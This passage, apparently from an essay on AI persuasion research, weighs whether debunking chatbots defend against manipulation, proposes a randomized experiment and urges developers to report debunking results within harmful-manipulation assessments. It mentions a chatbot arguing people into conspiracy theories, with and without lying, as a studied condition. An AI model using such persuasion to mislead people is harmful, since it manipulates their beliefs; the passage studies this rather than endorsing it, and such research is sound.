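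The defensive reading holds only if protective messages reach people who are hearing the other side, and reach them in time. Conspiracy theorists who accept payment to talk to a debunking chatbot have agreed to hear opposing arguments, which a committed militia recruiter would not do. The attacker can also lie freely, while an honest defender can make only true claims. That restriction halved a chatbot's effect when it argued for conspiracy theories but did not reduce its effect when it argued against them. This favours the defence on factual questions, though perhaps not on fear and resentment, which a speaker can feed with true stories.

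Researchers could test the defence directly by randomly assigning people to receive a mildly misleading message, a protective conversation, both or neither. The conversation works as a defence if the message does less damage among people who had the conversation. Varying the order would show whether a warning before the message works better than a correction after it. Detecting a reduction in damage would take about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from the message or the conversation alone. The message would also have to use a claim that researchers can safely correct.

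Developers also have a practical reason to give both readings together. A company that advertises how well its model debunks conspiracy theories is publishing evidence of the model's persuasive power. The same result should also appear in its assessment of harmful manipulation, along with the direction of persuasion, the audience and the rules the model followed about truthfulness.
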